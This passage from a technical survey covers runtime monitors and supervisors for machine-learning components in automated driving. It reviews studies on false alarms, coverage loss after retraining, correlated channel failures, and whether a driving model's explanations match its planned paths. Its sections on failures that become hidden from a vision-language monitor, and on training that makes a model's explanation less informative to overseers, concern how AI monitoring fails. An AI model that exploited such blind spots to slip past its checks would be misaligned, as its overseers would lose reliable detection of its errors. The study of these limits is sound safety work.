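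In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor on deliberately damaged images. They took 4,110 photographs of speed signs and added haze and blur at five levels each, which gave 25 sets of images. They then labelled each set by how accurately a sign classifier read it. Sets with at least 70% of the signs read correctly were labelled "normal driving", those between 40% and 70% were labelled "limited speed", and those below 40% got a label meaning that the car should stop. A second network learned to assign these labels to single images and was right 92% of the time. Versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and the test images, so this figure may be somewhat too high. The monitor also predicts only the classifier's average accuracy on images of that quality, and the classifier may misread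 up to 30% of the signs in a set labelled "normal driving".

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) wanted a monitor that people could read. They described 6,127 road images by properties such as weather, scene, time of day, brightness and contrast, and recorded where a camera detector made mistakes. An algorithm grouped similar conditions and produced ten rules. One classifies the detector as unreliable on clear nights in city streets when brightness and contrast are low.

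Salvi and colleagues used the rules to exclude two groups of conditions from the operational design domain, then tested the monitor on new images from the remaining conditions. In about one image in 200, the detector missed a stopped car ahead. The monitor caught none of these misses and wrongly rejected 3% of the images. A neural network with the same inputs caught most of the misses but wrongly rejected 77% of the images. Salvi and colleagues argue that the restricted domain left the monitor little to improve. A simpler explanation may be that weather and average brightness contain very little information about whether a particular car is visible.

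### Three monitors on a landing approach

Few studies compare different kinds of monitor on the same network. Dario and colleagues compared them using 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The network failed to locate the runway accurately in 20% of the images. Besides the monitors for unfamiliar images and unusual activations, they used one with fixed rules, which checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range for a normal approach. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

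| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 19% |
| Unusual activations | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same percentage in both columns. On these images, the monitors for position and for unfamiliar images are barely better than random, and only the activation monitor is clearly useful. Dario and colleagues regard the three as complementary because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But random monitors would show much the same pattern, so this is weak evidence. The monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones might do well on the same test.

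### Hundreds of false alarms an hour

Even a much better monitor produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a network processes 10 frames a second and is wrong in one frame in 10,000. A monitor detects 95% of the errors and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other frames. In an hour, the network processes 36,000 frames, and the monitor produces

$$36{,}000\times 0.0001\times 0.95\approx 3.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 36{,}000\times 0.9999\times 0.01\approx 360$$

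correct and false alarms respectively. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, and a car that braked at every alarm would brake about every ten seconds. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one frame in 10,500.

Wrong frames are dangerous mainly when they come in a row, because tracking software keeps an object in memory for a while after it is missed. In the design that Salvi and colleagues analyse, the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive missed frames, or 0.9 seconds, and another five lead to a collision with a stopped car. An average of 3.6 wrong frames an hour could mean that one pedestrian is missed for 18 frames in a row, or 1.8 seconds, every five hours.

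Vardal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms before the car reacts. Waiting for three in a row delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the car would react to false alarms about once every 28 hours.

Successive frames look alike, however, so whatever caused a false alarm is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the chance of another false alarm in the next frame is 90%, the 360 false alarms form about 36 episodes an hour, each lasting a second on average. Waiting for three alarms in a row removes only seven of these episodes. To remove nine-tenths of them, the car would have to wait for 23 alarms in a row. At 15 m/s, it would travel 33 metres during that 2.2-second delay, which is more than the 22.5 metres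 it needs to stop.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, makes better use of the data because it takes the size of each deviation into account. In its simplest form it is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-m)$$

where e_t is the latest error and m is a value somewhat above the usual error. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum S_t exceeds a limit h. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, apply this method to forecasts of other road users' movements, which the car can compare with what they actually do. Suppose the usual error is 0.5 metres, m is 1 metre and h is 3 metres. A single error of 3 metres raises the sum to 2, after which it falls back to zero without an alarm. If the errors stay at 2 metres, the sum grows by 1 each time and passes the limit at the fourth reading.

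Guo and Su found that forecast errors switch between a low and a high level depending on the traffic, and that adapting the limit to the current level reduced both delays and false alarms. The designer still has to trade delays against false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring* (2026) seeks the shortest delay for a given cap on false alarms, and a stricter cap usually means a longer delay.

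### Who monitors the monitor?

Henriksson and colleagues called the basic objection a "catch-22" in 2019. If one deep-learning component supervises another, it is unclear whether the car is any safer. A monitor that must raise an alarm when the detector misses a pedestrian has no exact definition of a pedestrian, and neither does the detector. A third network added to check the monitor would have the same problem.

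Limiting a monitor to a yes-or-no answer does not by itself make its task easier. To notice every missed pedestrian, it would have to recognise pedestrians better than the detector does, in which case the carmaker should use it as the detector. Engineers can make the task easier to specify only by replacing it with a different one, such as checking whether the lens is blocked or the aircraft is on a normal approach. They can verify such checks with established methods. In a safety case, the checks support the claim that the network operates only in the conditions for which its developers tested it, but they do not show that its output is right in those conditions.

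Another reply is to test the monitor statistically, which requires labelled examples but no definition. A monitor also needs less evidence than a detector, because it is useful even when only moderately reliable. To claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of the detector's errors, engineers need to show that it caught all of 59 independent errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the detector misses a pedestrian once every five hours, collecting 59 errors takes about 300 hours of labelled driving. The claim holds for errors like those in the sample.

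Conditions on the road change, and the guarantee can fail when they do. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested this with a method that sets a camera detector's confidence threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of objects. The threshold τ must satisfy

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where n is the number of labelled images, R̂ is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the permitted share. The guarantee concerns the average over new images, and assumes that they come from the same conditions as the labelled ones. With α set to 20%, a threshold from clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night-time brought the misses back within the limit, but at the cost of 43 to 117 false detections per image. A limit of 20% is also very loose. For a limit of one in 10,000, the formula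 requires at least 9,999 images without a single miss.

Patel and Jung examined the same problem with lidar. They chose uncertainty thresholds that kept the share of wrong detections below a limit in one condition, then applied them in another. When they treated every frame as independent, the share of wrong detections could exceed the limit after a change from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. In rain, the AUROC score did not fall, so it did not reveal the problem. But frames from one drive are too similar to count as independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show that the thresholds met any of the target limits. Even with no errors, showing that a 1% limit is met at 95% confidence would take about 300 independent recordings, and about 300 more for each further condition.

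Engineers can at least state where the evidence is thin. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates a failure rate for each situation, such as rain at night, and weights each estimate by how often the situation occurs. If a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in rain at night and 1% otherwise, and rainy nights make up 2% of driving, the overall rate is about 1.4%, which hides the high miss rate on rainy nights. *CUBICS* also attaches an uncertainty to every estimate. In a simple case this is 2/(N + 2) after N observations, so it is 1 with no data and 0.2 after eight observations. These estimates can support a limited claim, for example that the detector is good enough on dry days, and the carmaker can exclude rainy nights until it has more data.

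Readable rules help with a different part of the safety case. If a rule links the detector's errors to dark city streets, a reviewer can ask whether that makes sense and trace the rule to a restriction on where the car may drive. But a rule can be easy to understand and still miss the errors, as all ten did with the stopped cars. The example safety case by Salvi and colleagues allows for about five missed stopped cars in every 10,000 frames, or 18 frames an hour at 10 frames a second. The rules make it easier to see where this figure comes from, but they don't make that many misses acceptable.

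The most convincing reply is to limit what the monitor can do. Suppose it can only lower the car's speed, as in the middle setting that Vardal and colleagues propose. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 10 metres from 10 m/s, compared with 22.5 metres from 15 m/s. If the monitor misses an error, the car is no worse off than it would be without one. If it raises a false alarm, the car slows gently, which is annoying but much less dangerous than sudden braking. The safety case then needs no claim about how often the monitor is right. Bansal and colleagues set a similar rule for their obstacle supervisor, which may use learned outputs only if its original guarantee still holds.

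This works only if 15 m/s is already a safe speed without the monitor. If the carmaker instead justifies driving at 15 m/s by arguing that the monitor will slow the car whenever perception is poor, a missed alarm can cause a crash. The monitor is then part of the trusted base, and the carmaker again has to show that a learned model works.

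## What can be supervised when one network does the whole driving task?

An end-to-end model may never produce the object list that most trajectory checks need. If it doesn't, a supervisor in a car approaching the stationary van can still check that the path starts at the car, that its bends are not too tight and that the tyres have enough grip to follow it. The supervisor cannot check the distance to the van, because no part of the software gives the van's position.

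Some end-to-end models, such as the TransFuser++ that Bansal's team tested, also output a list of objects, but they typically calculate it from the same internal numbers as the path. A supervisor that checks the path against the list would catch a path into a listed van, but if the network has missed the van altogether, the list will probably omit it too.

A carmaker can also give the supervisor its own perception, read signals from inside the driving software, compare the path with the model's written explanation, or run a second driving system in parallel.

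### Checking the path against separate perception

In *AutoAgent0* (2026), researchers from UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, UT Dallas and Stanford put a supervisor around existing end-to-end models without retraining them. A separate learned detector finds objects using a camera, lidar and radar. Where its results disagree with the lidar data, a vision-language model can examine the camera image and decide whether to keep or remove the object. A program with fixed rules then scores each path that the driving model proposes:

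$$\text{score}=N\cdot D\cdot P\cdot\frac{5T+5E+2L}{12}$$

N is 0 if the path leads to a collision within the period checked, and 1 otherwise. This period is at least 1.5 seconds for vehicles and fixed objects and at least 3 seconds for pedestrians, and it is longer if the car needs more time to stop. D is 1 if the path ends in a lane, 0.5 if it ends on the shoulder and 0 if it ends off the road. T is 0 if the time to a possible collision is too short, and P is 0 if that time is too short because of a pedestrian. E measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the path ends within 1.5 metres of the centre of a lane. The supervisor accepts a path that scores at least 0.43.

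Engineers can inspect these rules, but a path that passes may still be dangerous. If the time to a collision with another car is too short, T is 0, but a path with full marks for everything else still scores 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. In the main configuration, the map check covers only the end of the path, so a path that cuts across a pavement and returns to the lane can also pass. The supervisor also predicts only one movement for each vehicle, assuming that its driver keeps steering and accelerating as before, whereas a reachability check would allow for other actions. A pass therefore shows that the path meets the rules only if the detected objects and predicted movements are right. The detector and the vision-language model remain in the trusted base.

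If the supervisor rejects every path, the vision-language model chooses from a library of fifteen manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary code calculates a path for that manoeuvre, and the same rules check it. If the path is rejected, the model receives the reason and can choose again. If no manoeuvre passes, the car brakes.

The researchers tested the system on 200 simulated routes, half of them with unusual events such as animals crossing the road. The table shows the results for the driving model SparseDriveV2 as they added one part after another.

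| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With scene correction as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with perfect scene data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule-based check alone prevented most of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because braking was its only response to a rejection. Adding scene correction reduced collisions further and increased the number of completed routes. This step was tested only as a whole, so the vision-language model's contribution is unknown. Recovery manoeuvres got the car past obstacles, but it collided almost three times as often as when it simply braked. Even with perfect scene data, the car had about one collision every nine routes, so perception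 errors cannot account for all the collisions.

The detector came from another end-to-end model, BridgeDrive, with extra modules for pedestrians and fixed obstacles. When BridgeDrive also drove the car, the supervisor shared much of its perception with the model it was checking. The number of failed routes then fell by about a third, compared with more than half for the two other driving models. Shared errors may explain the smaller reduction, but BridgeDrive failed on only 15% of routes to begin with, and those may have been the hardest ones.

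The researchers also tried other supervisors on 160 of the routes. One that used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lowered the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%. This was not a fair test of the formulas, because the supervisor's braking could replace the model's path only if the braking scored higher. In one run with animals on the road, the supervisor requested braking, but the model's path scored higher and the car collided. Letting the score overrule the supervisor violates the first premise of the safety proof, which is that the car follows only paths that have passed the check.

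Speed is also a problem. Claude Opus 5, the vision-language model in the main tests, typically took 4.7 seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and the simulator paused while it chose. A real car at 15 m/s would travel about 70 metres in that time. The rule-based check took about 0.08 seconds for a batch of paths, so a carmaker could more plausibly use that check in a moving car, with braking as the immediate response.

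### Predicting collisions from internal messages

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a small network to predict collisions from the messages that the parts of a driving system send each other. The network estimates the risk of a collision in the next three seconds from the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and the control commands over five successive updates, which span about a quarter of a second. It takes only 2.5 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor.

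They tested the monitor on Apollo, Baidu's modular driving software, in simulated motorway cut-ins and at a simulated junction. They set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of safe frames would trigger a false alarm. The monitor raised an alarm in all 25 motorway runs that ended in a collision and in 98 of the 99 at the junction. But the published precision figures imply that it also raised one in 42 of the 50 motorway runs without a collision, and in 26 of the 33 at the junction. A run lasts hundreds of frames, so even a 5% rate per frame makes at least one false alarm likely.

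The typical motorway warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision, but Cheng and colleagues had labelled frames as dangerous only in the last three seconds. More than half of these warnings therefore began on frames labelled safe. Some may have been early signs of the collision, and others false alarms that happened to precede it.

The monitor's errors can also guide its further training. The software runs new simulations, measures how wrong the monitor's estimates are in each, and concentrates on situations similar to those where the errors are large or vary a lot. After six hours of this, the share of dangerous frames that the monitor detected rose from 49% to 56% on the motorway and from 65% to 75% at the junction. Six hours of randomly chosen simulations raised the share to 70% at the junction but lowered it to 43% on the motorway.

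Everything in this monitor except the alarm threshold is learned. If it raises no alarm, that means only that the latest messages do not resemble those that came before collisions in the simulator. If perception misses the van, the messages may look just like those on an empty road.

An end-to-end model may not have these messages. Cheng and colleagues expect the method to work with other designs if developers adapt the part that reads the signals. But most of the method's performance came from the object list. A version that read only perception messages scored 28 on the motorway and 62 at the junction, compared with 30 and 68 for the full version, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed frames and false alarms. Without an object list, developers would have to use the network's activations, which gave weak results for the monitors in the previous section.

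### Comparing the path with the model's explanation

Some end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and text as input and output both a path and a text explanation of what the car is about to do. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, might output an explanation that the car is changing to the left lane because traffic ahead is slow, and then a path for the next 6.4 seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined whether a monitor could use such an explanation as a specification and check the path against it.

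The study collected 150 explanations and paths from simulations based on real drives. An explanation counted as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a sensible reason for it. Only 100 met all three conditions. Of the other 50, 43 contained a claim that the images did not support, such as that a vehicle was directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of staying in a lane, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

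In 26 of the 100 reliable cases, the path did not match the text. Finding these cases automatically is difficult, partly because a path that matches the text can appear not to. In one scene, the model's text described a slight move to the left to avoid a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent to the right. Relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the text described.

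The best monitor therefore calculates the path's position relative to the lane before a second AI model judges whether the path and the text agree. It selects the lane by

$$\text{lane}=\arg\min_j\sum_k e_{k,j}^2$$

where e is the distance of point k on the path from the centre of lane j. Because this selects the lane that fits the path best, a wrong turn into a side road could look like perfect lane keeping. The judge also gets the change in heading, which may reveal the turn.

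Yu and colleagues compared four judges with a program that used fixed rules to match phrases in the text to movements of the car.

| Monitor | Mismatches found, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Typical time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, without lane information | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
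| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo can produce a new path every tenth of a second. Of the judges with measured response times, only Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, is roughly that fast. Jev also raised the most false alarms.

A mismatch between the planned path and the model's explanation is a useful warning sign. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 matched paths (3%). But in a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five matched their explanations. This could happen if the model overlooks a van, writes that it will keep its speed because the lane is clear, and plans a path straight into the van. The path and the explanation would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

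The main test would not have included such an explanation, because people had already removed the unreliable ones. Nobody can remove them in a moving car. A program that did so would need perception independent of the model to establish whether the lane is clear. In this monitor, ordinary code calculates the position in the lane, but both the driving model and the judge are learned. A pass shows only that, in the judge's estimate, the path carries out the stated manoeuvre, so the manoeuvre may still be unsafe or the explanation false.

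Agreement between a model's explanation and its path also does not show that the explanation is the reason for the path. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which changing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning changed its path, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, did not affect its path. They also note that NVIDIA trained an earlier Alpamayo model to make its text and actions agree. Such training could make the monitor less informative, because a model can increase agreement by describing a bad path more accurately.

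The figures are rough because one person labelled most of the examples. The researchers also chose the examples for variety, so the figures do not measure how often a car would produce such errors in normal traffic.

### What developers state about their own cars

Waymo has tried to keep both the advantages of end-to-end training and the object list. Its components pass learned internal signals to each other, and developers can train them together. However, according to Waymo's 2025 description, the part of the model that generates paths also produces signals for validating them. If the separate onboard layer that checks every path relies on these signals, an error in the model could affect both the path and the check.

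Waymo calls the layer independent but does not say in either of its descriptions whether the layer has its own perception. It does say that the layer is AI-based and uses techniques including reinforcement learning. As evidence of safety, Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. This is strong evidence about the whole car, but it does not show how many unsafe paths the layer stops. To show that, Waymo would have to publish how often the layer intervenes and what happens when engineers deliberately feed it unsafe paths.

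In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end system for the main driving task and a "classical safety stack" in parallel. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, states that this provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, which suggests that the second system has its own perception. A complete second system is attractive because it can check the first, supply the missing object list and provide a fallback.

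A design with two driving systems also needs a rule for resolving their disagreements. If the end-to-end system plans to pass the van and the classical one plans to stop behind it, both paths may be safe, so a difference between them does not by itself justify intervening. NVIDIA's announcement does not explain how the classical system judges or overrides a path. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. If this evaluator chooses between the two systems, it belongs to the trusted base. So does the classical system's perception, and conventional driving systems normally also use neural networks to recognise objects.

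The public evidence does not show how often the classical system catches an unsafe path from the end-to-end one. The CLA had the highest overall safety score of any car that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test organisation, assessed in 2025. Kani also reports that NVIDIA's operating system meets the requirements of ASIL D and that the driving software passed an assessment by the testing company TÜV Rheinland against UN requirements for complex electronics. A direct test of the classical system would make the end-to-end system overlook an obstacle and record whether the car still stops in time.

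For now, the CLA's system only assists a driver, who must supervise it. NVIDIA describes a similar combination in the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class as ready for a higher level of automation. The missing evidence would matter much more at that level, because the car would no longer depend on a driver to intervene.

The error rates that Yu and colleagues measured for Alpamayo 1.5 do not fill this gap, because they do not describe the software in the CLA. NVIDIA presented the CLA as the first passenger car to feature Alpamayo, but The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that the company intended the large model as a "teacher" in the cloud, with smaller versions eventually running in cars.

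Other developers trust the driving model itself more. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems that they say can reason like humans. Such a model might handle situations no programmer foresaw. Thirumalai replies that Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety requirements at the scale it operates. Axios gives no figures for this comparison, and points out that strict standards would favour Waymo because of its long head start.

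Tesla relies on cameras alone, which also limits the kind of supervisor it could add. It cannot use a simple lidar detector like the one Bansal's team analysed. A separate check of whether the lane is clear would have to interpret camera images, which generally takes another neural network.

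## How reliable is a supervisor once false alarms, shared faults and retraining are counted?

Most of the experiments so far tested a supervisor with a single version of the driving software. In use, carmakers retrain that software often, and each version gets into different kinds of trouble. The supervisor's coverage, the probability that it catches a hazardous situation in time once one has arisen, depends on what kinds of trouble these are. If the driving software creates H hazardous situations per million kilometres and the coverage is c, the number of accidents per million kilometres is

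$$A = H\,(1-c)$$

If the driving software creates 100 hazardous situations and the supervisor catches 90% of them, the car has 10 accidents. Suppose the company retrains the software and it then creates only 40. The car would have 4 accidents if the supervisor still caught 90%, but if it now catches only 70%, the car has 12, more than before the software improved.

Coverage can drop even if the supervisor is unchanged, because coverage is an average over different kinds of hazard. For example, a supervisor might always prevent collisions with stationary vehicles but never prevent collisions with pedestrians who step out from behind them. If the old software created 90 vehicle hazards and 10 pedestrian hazards, and the retrained software creates 28 and 12, coverage falls from 90% to 70%, mostly because retraining removed hazards that the supervisor would have caught anyway. Accidents rise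 from 10 to 12 only because there are two more pedestrian hazards. If there were still 10, coverage would have dropped to 74% with no change in accidents, so lower coverage alone does not mean a more dangerous car.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes judging the pair by how much safety the supervisor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much availability is lost. In the example, the supervisor prevents 90 accidents before retraining and 28 afterwards, while the remaining accidents rise from 10 to 12.

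### Five versions of one driver

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) examined whether this can happen by testing a learned driver at five stages of its training in the CARLA simulator. The driver was a single end-to-end network trained by reinforcement learning. Its supervisor contained no machine learning and used a lidar that the driver did not. It located objects, estimated their speed from two successive measurements, and braked when the car came too close to stop.

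Each version drove 2,400 trips through a simulated town, covering 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. These trips were run without the supervisor to measure how many crashes the driver would cause by itself.

The researchers measured the supervisor's coverage, the share of crashes it prevented, by recording the driver's commands and replaying them. The supervisor could raise alarms throughout the replay but could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Repeating the trips with the supervisor switched on would not have measured coverage, because an early false alarm might have slowed the car and the situation that led to the crash might then never have arisen.

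The table compares the second and fifth versions, the two that crashed least without the supervisor. Crashes are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Driver alone, version 2 | Driver alone, version 5 | Coverage, version 2 | Coverage, version 5 | With supervisor, version 2 | With supervisor, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
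| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

The supervisor made every version safer. On its own, version 5 drove better than version 2 at all four traffic levels, but with the supervisor it crashed more often than version 2 did. With twice the vehicles, version 5 had 26% fewer crashes than version 2 when neither was supervised and 18% more when both were. Applying the coverage measured on version 2 to version 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual figure was 0.174.

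The damage would have been easy to overlook. With the supervisor, version 5 crashed less often than version 4 at every level of traffic, so a developer who compared each version only with the previous one would have seen the last step as an improvement.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that carmakers must quantitatively assess the driver and supervisor together every time the learned part changes. This takes much more work than testing each separately and multiplying the results, as is commonly proposed.

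### Does this happen outside one simulation?

Even the best version of the simulated car crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in the lightest traffic, and the researchers stopped training early so that there would be enough crashes to count. They offer their figures as proof that the effect exists, but say that it may be common or rare in real cars and that a safety argument cannot assume it is rare.

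All five versions also seem to come from a single training run, and another run might have given different results. The paper gives no margins of error. With 600 trips per version at each traffic level, the drop in coverage from 76% to 57% is almost certainly real, but the 4% rise in crashes in the lightest traffic could easily be chance.

The paper also doesn't establish why coverage dropped. One possibility is that the later driver went faster. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 1.1 seconds to stop from 8 m/s (29 km/h). From 50 km/h, the highest speed in the simulation, it needs two seconds, which is all the time the supervisor had. If speed was the cause, a supervisor that could brake earlier would have lost less coverage.

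No one seems to have published a replication with a mature driving system. The closest later result comes from a simulated robot arm that puts a cube in a tray. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model judged from a camera image whether each attempt had succeeded. This monitor did not change during training, and the robot learned only from successes that the simulator had confirmed, so it had no opportunity to learn to fool the monitor.

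With training, the robot's success rate rose from 67% to 97%. Among failures where the gripper was still holding the cube above the floor of the tray, the monitor mistook 31% for successes without the training and 50% with it. More of the failures that remained after training had the cube below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the monitor accepted as successes 148 of 160 failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with it above.

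However, the trained robot still did better overall. Failures of this kind that got past the monitor fell from 5.0% of all attempts to 0.9%, because few such failures remained. Part of the change also came from how the researchers fitted the robot's movements, since fitting them to all attempts, good and bad, raised the monitor's error rate to 41%. The experiment supports the claim that training can leave behind failures that are harder to detect, but not the more alarming claim that the whole system gets worse. The simulated car is still the main evidence for that second claim.

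### What survives an update

Supporters of supervisors sometimes argue that a carmaker could update the learned component without having the car approved again. Whether they are right depends on the kind of evidence the first approval was based on.

A proof like the induction for emergency trajectories remains valid with a new planner as long as that planner cannot bypass the check. The carmaker has more to do after retraining perception, because a supervisor that reads the object list depends on assumptions about that list. A new network that detects pedestrians more often but locates them less accurately could violate those assumptions.

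A measured coverage figure no longer applies after retraining, because it describes the hazards that the earlier version created. A measured false-alarm rate no longer applies either. A new planner that passes parked cars more closely may be just as safe and still make the supervisor brake more often. The ride would then be worse even though the proof was still valid.

Changes to the car itself can also invalidate a proof. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a simple vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. A supervisor corrected the learned controller's commands to keep every obstacle further away than the braking distance

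$$d=\frac{m v^2}{2F}$$

where m is the vehicle's mass, v is its speed towards the obstacle and F is its braking force. The researchers then changed the mass and the braking force without telling the supervisor, and the vehicle began to collide, mainly when it was heavy or its brakes were weak. Once they gave the supervisor the new values, the collisions stopped, and they did not have to retrain the controller for this. With weak brakes the supervisor now intervened more often, as it should.

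The car that needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s would need 27 metres with a load that adds 20% to its mass, if its brakes could produce no more force. Stolz and colleagues propose software that links the supervisor to the engineers' other models of the vehicle, so that a change in one updates the other. This works for changes that somebody records, such as a new brake design, but wear on the brake pads has to be measured first.

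### Why two channels fail together

The failure probabilities of redundant channels can also be multiplied only if the channels fail independently. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers a car with two independent sensing systems, each only as good as a human driver. If each fails with probability p, both fail with probability p², which the paper puts at 4 in 10 billion, or 50,000 times better than a human.

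The calculation is correct for independent failures, but channels that share no parts can still find the same situations difficult. Let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that channels A and B fail in a particular situation, and p_A and p_B their averages over all driving. If chance alone decides which of them fails within a given situation, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(q_A, q_B)$$

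The last term, the covariance, is positive when situations that are difficult for one channel tend to be difficult for the other. Suppose it rains heavily during 1% of driving, and each channel misses one obstacle in 10 in heavy rain and one in 10,000 otherwise. Each channel then misses about 11 obstacles in 10,000 on average, and multiplying the two averages gives about one joint miss in 830,000 obstacles. But in heavy rain both channels miss the same obstacle one time in 100, so the joint miss rate over all driving is about one in 10,000, more than 80 times the rate found by multiplying the averages.

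The covariance can also be negative. Low sun blinds a camera but doesn't affect radar, while a metal plate in the road may confuse radar but be clearly visible to a camera. Combining different kinds of sensor exploits this, and it helps most with difficulties that affect only one kind.

Some faults affect every channel at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults, which shift the positions the software calculates from sensor data while each sensor still appears to work normally. A frozen or late data frame can also corrupt the information before the software combines the sensor data. A supervisor and a planner that use the same outdated map will both treat a closed lane as open. Two networks trained on data without overturned lorries may both fail to recognise one. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that the errors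 of simple networks processing data from the same sensor generally do not have low correlation. The study did not test networks with different sensors, but warns against assuming that such networks are independent.

### Redundancy in a production car

BMW had to deal with this problem in its first car that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its developers describe the system in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025). One channel combines data from all the sensors and normally drives the car. Separate checks based on individual sensors test whether the car is meeting its safety constraints, and if two or more find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

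In a simplified example with made-up figures, a camera, a lidar and a radar channel encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The developers estimate the three miss probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. The vote fails if at least two channels miss the same pedestrian. For independent channels the probability is

$$p = p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

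Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters to support the same figure, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by 99%. The figure therefore depends heavily on that assumption. If a shared cause made two channels miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the vote would fail about ten times as often as estimated, and a test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem.

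Werling and colleagues give examples of such causes. Radar and lidar software both sometimes have trouble telling stationary objects from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. A slippery road can make the steering fail and then defeat the fallback, which relies on braking. The developers train the channels on separate data, look for shared influences in planned experiments, and add any they find to the risk calculation. They think such influences can be reduced but not eliminated. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise requires carmakers to verify that redundant channels are independent or to include the dependence in their statistics.

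The voting system's developers keep the original ASIL for all its channels. ISO 26262 would let them lower it through ASIL decomposition only if each channel met the original safety requirement by itself, and none can, because each sometimes misses an object.

### A product that engineers may use

There is one case in which multiplying is legitimate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, pair a complex channel A, which certainly contains faults, with a channel B so simple that it may contain none. "Perfect" here means that B never fails in any situation it will meet. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, put it, a simple product then gives a cautious limit:

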